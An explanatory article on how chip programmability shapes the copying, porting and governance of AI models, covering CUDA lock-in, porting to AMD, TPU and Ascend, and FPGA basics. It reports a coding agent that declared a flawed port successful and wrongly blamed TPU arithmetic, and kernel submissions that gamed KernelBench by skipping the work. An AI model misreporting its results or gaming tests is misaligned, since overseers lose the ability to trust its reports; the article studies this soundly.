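# How hardware programmability affects the copying of AI designs and control of access to compute

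## What programmability means, and what there is to copy in an AI design

The chips that run AI differ in programmability, which is how far an owner can change what a chip does after it is manufactured. A graphics processor runs any suitable software its owner loads, so the owner can replace one AI model with another in minutes. A chip with a single model built into its circuit can only run that model. Most AI hardware falls between these two.

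Anyone who obtains an AI design as a file can use it if they have a chip that can run it. Copying a chip requires a factory, and the factories that make advanced chips are few and easy to monitor. Governments have based policies on this difference, including US export rules for AI chips.

An AI model is a mathematical procedure with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the long computation that finds good values for the weights, and inference is running the finished model. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, while running one copy takes far fewer.

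### The four layers of an AI design

Copying "an AI" can mean copying any of at least four things, and a copier can easily get one without the others.

The model is the layer that gets the most attention. It consists of a description of its structure (how many layers of calculation it has and how they connect) and the weights, which are stored as a file. Google surveyed six of its working neural networks in July 2016 and found that each had between 5 million and 100 million weights (Sato and Young, 2017, *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)*). Storing the weights less precisely shrank one well-known image-recognition model from 91 megabytes to 23. Leading models today are thousands of times bigger, but they still fit on ordinary storage. Someone copying a model needs the weights file, the description of the structure, and enough chips to hold and run the model.

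A copier also needs the software that runs the model and the right kind of chip to run it on. Programmers usually write models in a general framework such as PyTorch, and a compiler turns the result into instructions for a particular chip. The software relies on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on one kind of chip. To use a different kind of chip, someone has to port the software, which means rewriting it for that chip.

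The circuit description sits below the software. Engineers write it as text in a language such as Verilog, and it reads a lot like a computer program, except that it specifies which signals go where. Anyone who has the description can either compile it into a configuration file and load that onto a reconfigurable chip, or have a new chip made from it.

Making a chip requires the last layer, the physical layout. Design tools convert the circuit description into a network of standard cells, which are small ready-made groups of logic gates, then place the cells and route the wires between them. The tools produce a file of shapes, which a foundry (a company that manufactures other companies' chips) uses to make the masks that print the pattern onto silicon. The cells are normally designed for one foundry's process, so the layout is of little use at another. Someone copying a design at this layer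 needs the file and a foundry willing and able to build from it.

Someone who steals a model's weights still has to find hardware to run them, while stealing a GPU's layout and managing to get the chip manufactured does not provide a model.

### The kinds of chip, from most to least flexible

The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor in every laptop. Google Cloud's customer guide *TPU architecture* lists word processing, rocket-engine control, bank transactions and image classification as jobs for the same CPU. A graphics processing unit (GPU) also runs software, but it has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications that do not depend on one another, so a GPU does about ten times as much work as a CPU in the same time on a typical training job.

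A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a grid of small logic blocks joined by wires and switches. Each block contains a lookup table, a tiny memory that lists the output for every combination of inputs. Loading a file called a bitstream fills in the tables and sets the switches, and the chip then behaves as the circuit the file describes. That circuit can even be a processor that runs its own software. In one sense the FPGA is the most flexible chip, since its owner can change the circuit itself. It ranks below the GPU here because designing a circuit is slower and harder than writing a program.

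An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one kind of task, with a circuit that nobody can alter once the chip is made. The term covers two very different kinds of chip. Programmable accelerators, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), have a fixed circuit but can run many different models as software. Hardwired-model chips, which the company Taalas makes, have one model's weights built into the circuit.

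| Kind of chip | What the owner can change | What nobody can change after manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Any software | The circuit |
| GPU | Any suitable software, ideally with many parallel calculations | The circuit |
| FPGA | The working circuit, through a new bitstream | The stock of logic blocks, memory and wiring |
| Programmable accelerator | The model, its weights and the sequence of operations | The circuit and its short list of operations |
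| Hardwired-model chip | Little beyond the input | The circuit and the base model |

Not every ASIC belongs in the bottom row, though a lot of writing on AI hardware treats them all as if they did. The TPU is the plainest counterexample. Sato and Young call programmability a design goal of the first version, which had about a dozen instructions for jobs such as reading weights from memory, multiplying matrices and applying the simple functions that follow each multiplication. Three quite different families of neural network ran on it. *Tools and Methodologies for System-Level Design* (2025) explains that an ordinary computer sends the TPU its instructions, and that the chip handles arrays of many sizes, whereas older video-coding circuits typically worked on blocks of 8 by 8. Google Cloud customers now run models on TPUs from PyTorch and JAX, two general frameworks, although a TPU can't run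 ordinary software such as a word processor.

The confusion comes from using "programmable" for two different properties. *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (Sudarshan, Arora and Chhabria, 2026) follows an earlier study in separating them, noting that an ASIC can have a programmable architecture even though nobody can reconfigure its circuit. But the paper ignores this distinction when it compares the lifetime carbon emissions of FPGAs and ASICs. It assumes that each new application needs a new ASIC, and on that basis finds that FPGAs have lower emissions for neural networks starting at three applications. The assumption is reasonable for a chip that does one job, but a TPU can run a new model when its owner loads different weights and instructions, so much of the FPGA's advantage from reuse disappears.

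### Why flexibility costs speed and energy

Buyers don't all choose the most flexible chip because flexibility takes energy. Matrix multiplication consists of many dot products, each of which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. *Snitch* (Zaruba, Schuiki and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the energy a general-purpose processor uses for one step of a dot product. The step takes 317 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), of which the multiplication and addition account for 28, or about 9%. The other 289 go to fetching the numbers, keeping track of the position in the lists and returning to the start of the loop, tasks that take up four of the step's five instructions.

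That processor is simple and handles one pair of numbers at a time, so the 9% figure does not apply to all programmable chips. A GPU applies each instruction to many numbers at once, which spreads the bookkeeping across them. But it has other overheads. Zaruba and colleagues explain that a GPU keeps many part-finished tasks in on-chip memory so that it can switch whenever one is waiting for data, and that both the memory and the scheduling hardware use energy.

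The TPU leaves most of this out. The first version had 65,536 arithmetic units in a 256 by 256 grid, each wired directly to its neighbours. The chip reads a number from memory once and uses it in many multiplications as it crosses the grid, without returning it to storage in between. Control logic, the part of a chip that determines what happens next, took up under 2% of the area. Sato and Young say the grid is very good at multiplying matrices but poorly suited to general computation.

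With FPGAs the problem is mostly the wiring. On an ASIC the designers draw each wire where they want it. On an FPGA a signal has to pass through a series of programmable switches, and every switch slows it down. In realistic designs the delay from routing is often two to five times the delay from the logic, as Darvishi (2025), in *Pipeline-Stage-Resolved Timing Characterization*, reports. (Darvishi's own experiment compares an older-generation FPGA with a newer-generation ASIC, so it explains the cause of the slowdown but gives no fair measure of its size.)

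Sudarshan and colleagues compare FPGAs with ASICs using ratios from earlier studies. To match an ASIC's performance on neural networks, an FPGA needs 4 times the chip area and 3 times the power. For image processing, it needs 7.4 times the area and 1.25 times the power, and for cryptography there is no penalty. The penalty for reconfigurability therefore depends heavily on the task, and "FPGAs are several times worse" is only a rule of thumb, even for AI.

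### Three meanings of "replication"

Replicating an AI design can mean making another copy of it, reusing it on different hardware, or modifying it. For the same design, some of these can be much harder than others, so a claim that AI is "easy to replicate" may be true of only some of them.

Copying a set of weights that runs on GPUs takes only as long as downloading it. Running those weights on a TPU requires porting any kernels that the TPU's software doesn't already supply. Modifying the model requires further training, which takes computing power and skill but no help from the chip's maker.

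A bitstream can also be copied like any other file, but it works only on the FPGA it was compiled for, because the circuit must be placed and routed again for each FPGA architecture. Making serious changes to it requires the underlying circuit description, which the copier may not have. Getting a second copy of a hardwired-model chip means buying one, if the seller agrees, and changing the base model requires a new chip.

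Programming an existing chip generally takes much less time than designing a new one. In their carbon model, Sudarshan and colleagues assume that writing a new application for an existing CPU, GPU or FPGA takes roughly two to ten weeks, plus time to compile and test it, while a chip design project takes roughly one to three years. Google took 15 months to design, verify, build and deploy the first TPU, which its engineers regarded as a sprint.

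Programmability makes reuse and modification easier, but it doesn't reduce the cost of making another chip. A GPU's circuit is as fixed as a TPU's, and copying either one requires layout files, masks and a foundry. Even the most flexible AI hardware, which can run almost any model, is therefore very hard to reproduce.

### Hwang's argument from 2018

*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) was an early attempt to work out what this means for society. Hwang started from the trade-off between performance and flexibility and asked where AI computation would physically happen.

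Hwang expected training to remain in a small number of central facilities, used by those with the money to own or rent them, because it needed so much computing power and energy. Inference would spread to devices such as cameras and phones, because specialised chips use less power and could run a finished model without a connection to a data centre. Hwang thought this would help privacy, since a phone could sort its owner's photos without uploading them, but the same chips would make surveillance practical in places with poor connections. People with harmful aims would also no longer depend on cloud services, where a provider has some chance of noticing them and cutting them off.

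The other half of the argument is that hardwired models are harder to repair. If a model running in the cloud turns out to be biased or easy to manipulate, the provider can correct it once for everybody. If the model is hardwired into a chip inside a product, fixing it requires a new processor, and the manufacturer may have no central way to change units already sold. Hwang thought this would push companies to check more before release and regulators to place duties on developers before distribution, since later remedies would be slow and expensive.

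The hardware behind this has changed since 2018. FPGAs and ASICs were then mostly inference chips, held back in training by limited numerical precision and slow access to memory, although Hwang noted that the newest TPU could train. No major company was mass-producing AI ASICs for public sale. Google claimed its TPU ran inference 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs of the day, and Nvidia, the leading GPU designer, objected that the comparison left out its latest chips. Google now rents out TPUs by the thousand from its own data centres, for training as well as inference. Specialisation alone hasn't taken AI out of the cloud, because a model needs a low-power chip to run on a phone, and some specialised chips are built for data centres instead.

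The repair argument is sound, but it applies to fewer chips than Hwang's wording suggests. Hwang groups FPGAs with ASICs as inflexible hardware that is hard to modify in the field. Yet the owner of a faulty FPGA can load a new bitstream, and the owner of a TPU, which is an ASIC, can load new weights. Only a chip with a hardwired model fully fits the description. An FPGA or accelerator sealed inside a product that can't receive updates comes close, though the obstacle is the product rather than the chip.

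Hwang also hedged the prediction about training. Methods that spread training over many small devices, or that need far fewer examples, might one day reduce its dependence on the large facilities.

### Why governments reach for the chips

Hwang concluded that hardware offers a point of control that software and data do not, because its production is more centralised and easier to monitor. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) credits Hwang as among the first to see this and develops the idea into a systematic case. The case is based on four properties of "compute", meaning processing power and the chips that supply it.

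Compute is detectable because a data centre for advanced AI can cover several football fields, draw more than 100 megawatts and require permits. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, or even cut its power, and a chip busy with one job is not available for another. It is quantifiable because an official can count chips and look up their speed. Very few companies can make it. By the paper's figures, which date from 2020 to 2024, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs, and only the Dutch company ASML made the machines that print the finest patterns.

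Access to data, algorithms and trained models is harder to control than access to compute. Once a dataset or an algorithm is public, copies cost almost nothing and no one can recall them. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Trained models are just as easy to copy, and attackers can steal weights that a company never meant to publish.

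Because GPUs are programmable, finding a data centre does not reveal whether it is training a language model or running a job that has nothing to do with AI. To learn which, a government needs the operator to monitor its customers and report on them, which raises privacy problems. Sastry and colleagues also concede that some data centres could be underground or inside other industrial buildings, and that some dangerous models may be small and specialised and need little compute. They add that running a single copy of even a large model takes so much less hardware than training it that finding every computer that runs one is extremely difficult. Control over chips is therefore weaker over someone with a copied model file and a modest number of GPUs than over those who want to train a leading model or serve one to millions of people.

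## How AI designs are copied and moved between GPUs and other programmable chips

Someone with a copied model file and enough GPUs can have the model answering questions the same day. The Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download the weights of its models. In April 2026 it released DeepSeek-V4-Flash under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and resell the model. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, has a guide to training the model on AMD hardware. According to the guide, the model has 284 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word).

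### From a download to a running service

The download contains the weights, a short configuration file that describes the model's structure, and a table for turning text into tokens. At one byte each, the weights total 284 gigabytes and take about 40 minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection.

The new owner then starts a serving program, such as vLLM or SGLang, which are both popular and free. The program reads the configuration file, assembles the model from parts in PyTorch and copies the weights into the GPUs' memory. When requests arrive, it groups them into batches so that the GPUs can process many at once.

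PyTorch breaks the model into operations. For each operation, it either picks a ready-made kernel from a library or has a compiler generate one. The compiler often merges several small operations into one kernel so that the GPU accesses memory less often. The GPU runs the kernels layer by layer (V4-Flash has 43 layers) and produces a probability for every possible next token. The serving program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

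Setting up a new model on a GPU can be fiddly, but setting it up again on the same kind of GPU is easy because the files, kernels and settings are identical. The second copy costs money to run, since it needs its own chips or a share of the first copy's. Making the copy costs almost nothing, and neither the model's developer nor the GPU's maker has to agree to it.

Modifying the model also takes much less computation than training it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, such as legal documents or conversations in a certain style. Adjusting every weight takes several times as much memory as inference, because the training program has to store extra numbers for each one. Many people therefore use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each large grid of weights W unchanged and learns two thin grids, B and A, whose product is added to it, so that the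 model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin grids are 8 numbers wide, W holds 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. People can share the thin grids as a small file, separately from the model. The original developer can't stop people from fine-tuning the model or sharing the results, even when the fine-tuning removes the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests.

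### Where a copy stops working

Memory is the most common obstacle. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, according to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an analysis of AMD's hardware and software. Storing V4-Flash at one byte per weight would leave 4 gigabytes free. That isn't enough, because the GPU also stores intermediate results for every token in every conversation to avoid computing them again. In a conventional design with 60 layers, these results can take up a quarter of a megabyte per token, or about 25 gigabytes for one conversation of 100,000 tokens.

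The usual solution is to split the model across several GPUs. These must exchange partial results many times for each token, so speed depends on the links between them. For AMD's Helios, a rack of 72 GPUs, Shan and colleagues give a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second per GPU for links inside the rack and 0.2 terabytes per second for network connections leaving it. Someone copying the model with the right number of GPUs but only ordinary network cables can load it, though it may run very slowly.

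Number formats can also make a model harder to move between chips. Developers increasingly store weights in 8 or even 4 bits, and a chip gets the full benefit only if its arithmetic units handle that format. Otherwise the software has to convert the numbers to a longer one. A model with 284 billion weights takes up 142 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and 568 gigabytes at 16, so someone with older chips may need four times as much memory for it.

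Copying is still possible despite these obstacles, but it requires more hardware or produces a copy that runs more slowly.

### One operation on its way to the chip

Moving a model to a different kind of chip is harder, and attention illustrates why. Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token to the ones before it. The model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query q and each earlier token's key k, then divides by √d, where d is the length of the lists, to get a score s = q·k/√d. It then takes the exponential of each score, divides each exponential by their sum so that the results add up to 1, and uses these results as weights to average the values.

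In PyTorch, attention takes one line of code. The straightforward way to run it uses three kernels. The first computes all the scores and writes them to memory, the second reads them back and turns them into fractions, and the third reads the fractions and uses them to average the values. For a text of 8,000 tokens, each attention "head" can have up to 64 million scores, and a model can have dozens of heads in every layer. The GPU therefore spends much of its time moving scores to and from memory.

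A method called FlashAttention avoids this by doing everything in one kernel. It loads a block of queries into the small, fast memory on the chip and goes through the keys and values one block at a time. For each query it keeps only the largest score so far (m), a running sum (ℓ) and a running total of weighted values (o). When a new block of scores arrives, it updates them:

- m′ = max(m, largest s in the block)
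- ℓ′ = ℓ · e^(m − m′) + Σ e^(s − m′)
- o′ = o · e^(m − m′) + Σ e^(s − m′) · v

After the last block, o divided by ℓ equals the three kernels' result, apart from rounding, and the full table of scores never goes to main memory.

The formulas are the same on every chip, but nearly everything else about the kernel depends on the hardware. The right block size depends on how much fast memory the chip has. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre GPUs use groups of 64, so a block has to be divided up differently on each. Huawei's Ascend chips, which are programmable accelerators, do matrix multiplications in one unit (the "Cube") and exponentials and sums in another (the "Vector" unit). The programmer has to schedule each handover between them, and attention needs two per block. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei test of AI-written kernels, puts a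 version of FlashAttention in the hardest of its four levels because both units have to work in step within one kernel.

### How CUDA tied designs to Nvidia's chips

CUDA is the software platform that Nvidia has offered for its GPUs since 2007. It includes an extension of the C++ language for writing kernels, a compiler, and libraries of tuned kernels for common jobs such as matrix multiplication and communication between GPUs. The compiler produces code only for Nvidia's chips.

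Researchers who used CUDA got good speed with little effort, and they published their code. Other researchers built on it, while engineers at Nvidia and elsewhere kept tuning the most important kernels. After more than fifteen years of this work, a new model normally runs on Nvidia's GPUs the day it comes out, while on other chips someone may have to write the missing kernels. *How AMD and Anthropic plan to build an AI factory* (Liang, 2026) argues that Nvidia's power in AI has always depended on this software as well as the performance of its GPUs.

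This lock-in comes from the growing amount of work needed to write kernels and has little to do with secrecy. Much CUDA code is public, and a competitor can read exactly what an attention kernel does. Gao and colleagues, writing about Ascend, point out that each new family of models brings new variants of attention, number formats are also multiplying, and people can no longer write kernels by hand fast enough to keep up.

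Meta uses a mixture of Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own MTIA accelerators to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company's long history of Nvidia-specific work complicates this, and describes redesigning hardware and software together so that AMD's GPUs can train models at high speed. The paper lists 58 authors, a crude measure of effort, but one that suggests getting large-scale training to run well on a second make of GPU took substantial work even with Meta's resources.

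### Porting to AMD, TPU and Ascend

AI designs written for Nvidia's GPUs are easiest to move to AMD's chips, since those are also GPUs. AMD's software platform, ROCm, has a kernel language that closely resembles CUDA, and a tool can translate much of the CUDA code automatically. PyTorch also runs on ROCm, so a model that uses only standard operations may need no changes.

A model that has been ported to a new chip may still run very slowly. In March 2026 Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ran on AMD's MI355X GPU but produced only 6.6 tokens per second for each user. The speed later rose to 78.9 tokens per second under the same load, about twelve times as fast. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* attributes the increase to one change in vLLM, which corrected how the program selected AMD's own attention kernels.

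Moving to Google's TPU is a bigger step, because it isn't a GPU and most TPU code goes through a compiler called XLA. PyTorch users have long relied on a bridge called PyTorch/XLA, which records operations instead of running them immediately, then compiles the recorded sequence into one program for the chip. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong without an error message. If the size of the data changes from one step to the next, XLA may recompile the program each time, which can take far longer than the step itself. If the TPU doesn't support an operation, the software may run it on the computer's CPU.

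CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA for Ascend, is the software layer between frameworks like PyTorch and the chip. Standard operations already have kernels. Gao and colleagues explain that for new operations, the programmer has to control the levels of memory, the shapes of the blocks and the schedule of the Cube and Vector units. They add that kernel tasks written for Nvidia's chips do not carry over directly because Ascend arranges its on-chip memory differently.

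Some researchers have tried to make the kernels themselves easier to move. One way is to write them in a language built around tiles, as blocks of data in a kernel are often called. The programmer writes "load this tile, multiply it by that one," and software for each chip handles the details. Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford group, did this first for Nvidia's GPUs and Apple's chips, then for AMD's GPUs with a package called HipKittens. The HipKittens attention kernels take about 500 lines of code, and on average they ran faster than all of AMD's own versions that the group tested. This suggests that AMD's official kernels ran well below the speed the hardware allows.

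DeepSeek uses a language of this type called TileLang, which began at Peking University and looks like Python. The programmer reserves tiles in the chip's fast memory, then writes a loop that copies in a tile of keys, multiplies it by the queries, updates the running totals, copies in a tile of values and multiplies again. The TileLang compiler works out how to divide each tile among the threads, lay it out in memory and load the next tile while the chip is still processing the current one. A separate back end then generates code for the particular chip. Gao and colleagues want their benchmark to cover languages compatible with Huawei's CANN, including TileLang.

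When DeepSeek published its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025, it provided kernels in both TileLang and CUDA. It recommended the TileLang versions for research, because they are easier to read, and the CUDA versions for high performance. Writing a first working version for a new chip takes much less work in a tile language, but reaching top speed still requires choosing tile sizes and schedules for that chip, and sometimes requires writing lower-level code instead.

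### Handing the port to an AI agent

Coding agents, AI systems that write code, run it and try again when it fails, have started to take over this work. In the most careful test so far, an October 2026 study, Sun and colleagues collected 148 PyTorch research projects that modify or fine-tune an existing model, and drew ten at random from those that looked feasible. They then gave Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, the task of moving each of the ten from an Nvidia GPU to a TPU.

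The agent ran the original code on an Nvidia L4 GPU for reference, then ran the same code unchanged on the TPU to see what broke. After that, it made its changes one attempt at a time. The researchers themselves checked whether the program ran, whether it really used the TPU, and whether the new version was faster and cheaper. They also checked whether the original paper's main finding still held or, if the GPU run had already failed to reproduce it, whether the TPU result matched the GPU result.

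Eight of the ten projects passed the test of the main finding. In three of those eight, the original code had failed to reproduce its own paper on the GPU, and the TPU version failed in the same way, as a good port should. Of the other two projects, one ran but gave worse results than before, and one never ran within the limit on attempts. Only three ports were both sound and cheaper to run than the original.

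Of 70 attempts, 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. Only one project ran on the first attempt with modified code. A person had to step in 2.4 times per project on average, sometimes only for practical matters such as access to machines. The most common problem was recompilation and related delays in PyTorch/XLA, which caused 13 failures across seven projects, all without an error message. In another project, the software kept using outdated copies of the model's weights, and only a comparison with the GPU run revealed the mistake.

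Running the agent cost only $2 to $23 per project, and the median port took it under two hours. These figures exclude failed runs, checks and human labour. The sample also skews towards easy cases because it consists of public research code with experiments small enough to run on a chip with 16 gigabytes of memory. A company's production system would be harder to port, though it would probably have better tests than these 148 projects, only seven of which came with any.

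In the study's best example of a silent failure, the agent moved LoRA+, a variant of LoRA, to a machine with four TPU chips. The program finished normally and the agent reported success, but accuracy had dropped from 86.53% to 84.89%. That is below the 85.6% that the original paper reports for ordinary LoRA, which LoRA+ was supposed to beat.

Sun and colleagues found the likely cause in gradient clipping. In each training step, the program calculates a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, and clips (shrinks) it if it is too large. The GPU calculated and clipped one gradient for all 32 examples in a batch. On the TPU machine, each of the four chips clipped its own gradient, calculated from eight examples, before the software averaged the four gradients.

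Suppose, for example, that the four chips get gradients of 3, −1, −1 and 0, and the limit is 1. If the program averages them first, the result is 0.25, which is under the limit and stays unchanged. If each chip first reduces its own gradient to the limit, the 3 becomes 1 and the average becomes −0.25. The training step then goes in the opposite direction, even though there was no error and every setting was copied correctly.

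When the researchers asked the agent to explain the lower accuracy, it wrongly attributed it to the TPU's less precise arithmetic. The same code reached 86.54% on a single TPU chip using the same arithmetic. The main study required the agent to compare its results with the GPU before the full run, but the researchers did not require this here. In the nine main projects that finished, the agent's final claims never went beyond what the researchers confirmed. A reference run on the original hardware therefore seems to make a big difference, but a copier without access to that hardware will have to do without one or rely on published figures.

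In October 2026, Google and Meta made porting easier by releasing TorchTPU, a successor to PyTorch/XLA that by default runs each operation as it is called. Sun and colleagues used it for another LoRA+ experiment, in which training took 1.98 hours, compared with 3.68 on the GPU, and cost 25% less. Accuracy was 0.16 percentage points lower, but that gap is too small to mean much from single runs. The agent didn't need to change any of the original files. It added three new ones, containing 28 lines of working code in total.

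### Testing AI-written kernels

Most projects in that study could use kernels that already existed. Writing new ones is a separate skill, and most of the tests for it cover Nvidia's chips. Gao and colleagues built CANN Bench to measure it on Ascend chips. It covers 53 operations, each with 20 public test cases and 80 that are kept hidden so that an agent can't tailor its kernels to the cases it has seen.

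The benchmark scores an agent's kernel out of 100. A kernel that doesn't compile gets zero. One that compiles gets 20 points, another 30 if its results are correct in every case, and up to 50 for speed. The speed scale runs from the time PyTorch already achieves on Ascend to a calculated limit for the hardware.

Much of CANN Bench's design is meant to prevent cheating. On KernelBench, an earlier benchmark for Nvidia's GPUs, some submissions called Nvidia's own library instead of doing the calculation in the new kernel. Others did nothing and passed because the memory for their output still contained the correct results from the reference run. CANN Bench bans such shortcuts, starts a fresh process for every operation, and gives no credit for speed unless it can trace the work to the submitted kernel. Claims about AI-written kernels are more reliable when the test had protections like these.

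Earlier results on Ascend, summarised by Gao and colleagues, show fast progress from a very low base. A system called EvoKernel raised the share of correct kernels from leading models from 11% to 83%. Another project, AscendKernelGen, trained a model specially to write Ascend kernels. On problems of medium difficulty, the share for which at least one of ten attempts compiled rose from 0% to 95.5%, though compiling is a much lower bar than being correct. The starting points were probably low because models have much less public code to learn from for Ascend than for CUDA. If so, CUDA's head start affects AI models that write code as well as human programmers, although special training can evidently make up for a lot of it.

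Speed gains are smaller when experts have already tuned the code. The agent AscendOptimizer made 127 existing operations from Huawei's own collection run 1.19 times as fast on average.

### Anthropic's three-day port

In November 2026, ahead of its planned stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that its model Claude Mythos Preview had got AMD's MI355X GPUs working in about three days. *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网), reports that Anthropic's presentation to investors compared this with 6 to 12 months by the traditional method, which normally takes dozens of engineers. Mythos wrote or ported nearly all of the kernels. Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said it did so "with basically no human intervention", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026).

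Mythos ported prompt processing for one Anthropic model and reached what the company calls a useful level of performance. The port did not include training, the full inference process or complete performance tuning, according to a note in the presentation reported by 新浪网.

During prompt processing, the model reads all the new input tokens together, so most of the work consists of large matrix multiplications, which suit a GPU well. When the model generates the reply, it produces one token at a time, and the GPU has to read the active weights and the stored keys and values from memory again for each one. This usually requires different kernels, including a different version of attention. Anthropic's comparison is still striking, but it covers about half of what a chatbot needs and doesn't specify a speed for "useful level".

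Earlier accounts had made the work sound more extensive. At an AMD event in July, Brown said that one engineer had set Claude to work on a rack of MI355 chips over a weekend and found performance still rising on Monday. 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, which covered the event for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, called this a complete port, including performance tuning. The later account for investors probably describes the same work but claims less, and a company is liable for what it tells investors.

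Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the claim, because a company that can switch suppliers easily can bargain for better prices. In July it agreed to deploy up to two gigawatts of AMD's next GPUs. The claim may still be true, and Anthropic will have to run real services on these chips. AMD had already described the new order as building on Anthropic's existing use of the MI355X.

### Is software lock-in ending?

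Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, argues that CUDA matters less if AI can write the low-level code that ties models to Nvidia. People stayed on Nvidia's chips mainly because engineers' time was expensive, and agents have made this kind of coding far cheaper. Shan and colleagues, who test AMD's software every day, once gave the company no chance of catching up with Nvidia. They now give it a "great chance" if it can solve its problems with production and testing. They also think AMD has an advantage in working with agents because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so agents can read and change them.

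But a port that works can still be too slow to be worth using. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* describes how AMD's engineers tuned DeepSeek's larger V4 model for the MI355X. After 26 days, each GPU was handling 110.5 times as much work as at the start, so the first working version had delivered less than 1% of what the chip could do. Agents can help with tuning too, and AMD's *GEAK V3* presents one that the company built for this purpose. They make weeks of tuning less work, but the tuning is still necessary.

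Tuning and checking kernels also requires hardware, because an agent has to run them on the real chip to find out whether they are correct and fast. One engineer may have dozens of agents running at once. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's engineers complain most about a lack of stable GPU clusters for development and testing. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD has less than a tenth of the capacity that Nvidia sets aside for this work, even counting 8,000 GPUs due to arrive during 2026. AMD could hire more engineers when they were the scarce resource, but now it has to keep back GPUs that it could otherwise sell.

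Some porting work also has to be repeated with each new chip. Nvidia's Rubin uses instructions very similar to those of the previous generation, so existing kernels mostly carry over. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's MI455X has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X and needs its own kernels. The MI455X is the chip that Anthropic has ordered in bulk, so much of the three-day port will need to be redone. How long that takes will be a better test of the claim than the original demonstration was.

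The way people use models also changes. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write that long sessions with many turns now dominate the traffic. Their benchmark, *AgentX*, tests whether CUDA's advantage holds up when models work as agents. In its test data, the model has already processed more than 95% of the input in a typical request, and the resulting keys and values are stored. Such sessions depend less on fast prompt processing and more on finding and moving stored data, so a port tuned for short questions in 2025 would need tuning again.

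Nvidia can also use the same agents. It has far more GPUs to test on, and the agents' models had far more CUDA code to learn from. So agents could make it easy to leave Nvidia while also helping Nvidia's software stay faster than its competitors', and a buyer who cares about cost per token might decide to stay with Nvidia.

On this evidence, lock-in is weakening, but unevenly. It has mostly disappeared for anyone who wants to run a well-known open-weight model on AMD's GPUs, because others have already done the work and published it. A company like Anthropic or Meta can now get its own models running on a second or third kind of chip at a reasonable cost. Lock-in is strongest for large-scale training, where a mistake like the gradient-clipping error can spoil weeks of work before anyone notices, and for chips like Ascend, which have less public code to build on.

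CUDA was never a dependable barrier for anyone trying to control AI through hardware, because Nvidia rather than a government created it, and did so for commercial reasons. Still, people who lost access to Nvidia's chips also lost the use of much of their software. Agents are making that second loss smaller by helping to port software to other chips, and the people doing the porting don't need permission from Nvidia or the model's developer. They do need enough of the new chips for both testing and use.

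## How circuit designs are copied and changed on FPGAs

On an FPGA, a file defines the circuit, so people can copy, change and share circuits in some of the ways they share programs. What they can do with a copy depends on whether they have the bitstream, which configures one model of chip, or the source code it was compiled from.

### Tables, switches and fixed blocks

A lookup table with two inputs stores four bits, one for each combination of inputs. If the bits are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the table acts as an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Changing the bits to 0, 1, 1 and 0 makes it output 1 only when the inputs differ. Tables on current chips usually have up to six inputs and therefore store up to 64 bits. Each table sits next to a flip-flop, a circuit that holds one bit and updates it at each tick of the chip's clock. With enough tables and flip-flops, an engineer can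 build any digital circuit.

Wires run in channels between the blocks, and a configuration bit sets each switch where the wires meet. According to *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024), this wiring takes up most of the chip's programmable area.

Multipliers made of lookup tables are big and slow, so FPGA makers also include blocks with fixed circuits. Some of these blocks are memories, and others, called DSP (digital signal processing) blocks, multiply and add. *Cruella* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the DSP block on one family of AMD chips, which computes P = (A + D) × B + C and can multiply a 27-bit number by an 18-bit one. An engineer can choose what goes into these blocks and where the results go, but can't change their circuits.

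### From source code to bitstream

Suppose an engineer wants a unit that multiplies two 2 by 2 matrices of 8-bit numbers. The simplest design has four cells in a square. The rows of the first matrix enter from the left and the columns of the second enter from the top, with the second row and second column starting one tick after the first. At each tick, every cell multiplies the two numbers it receives and adds the product to a running total. It then passes the number from the left to the right and the number from above down.

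If the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top-left cell computes 1 × 5 and then adds 2 × 7 to get 19. After four ticks the cells hold the product's entries, 19, 22, 43 and 50. The grid in Google's TPU works similarly, but its weights stay in place and the totals move.

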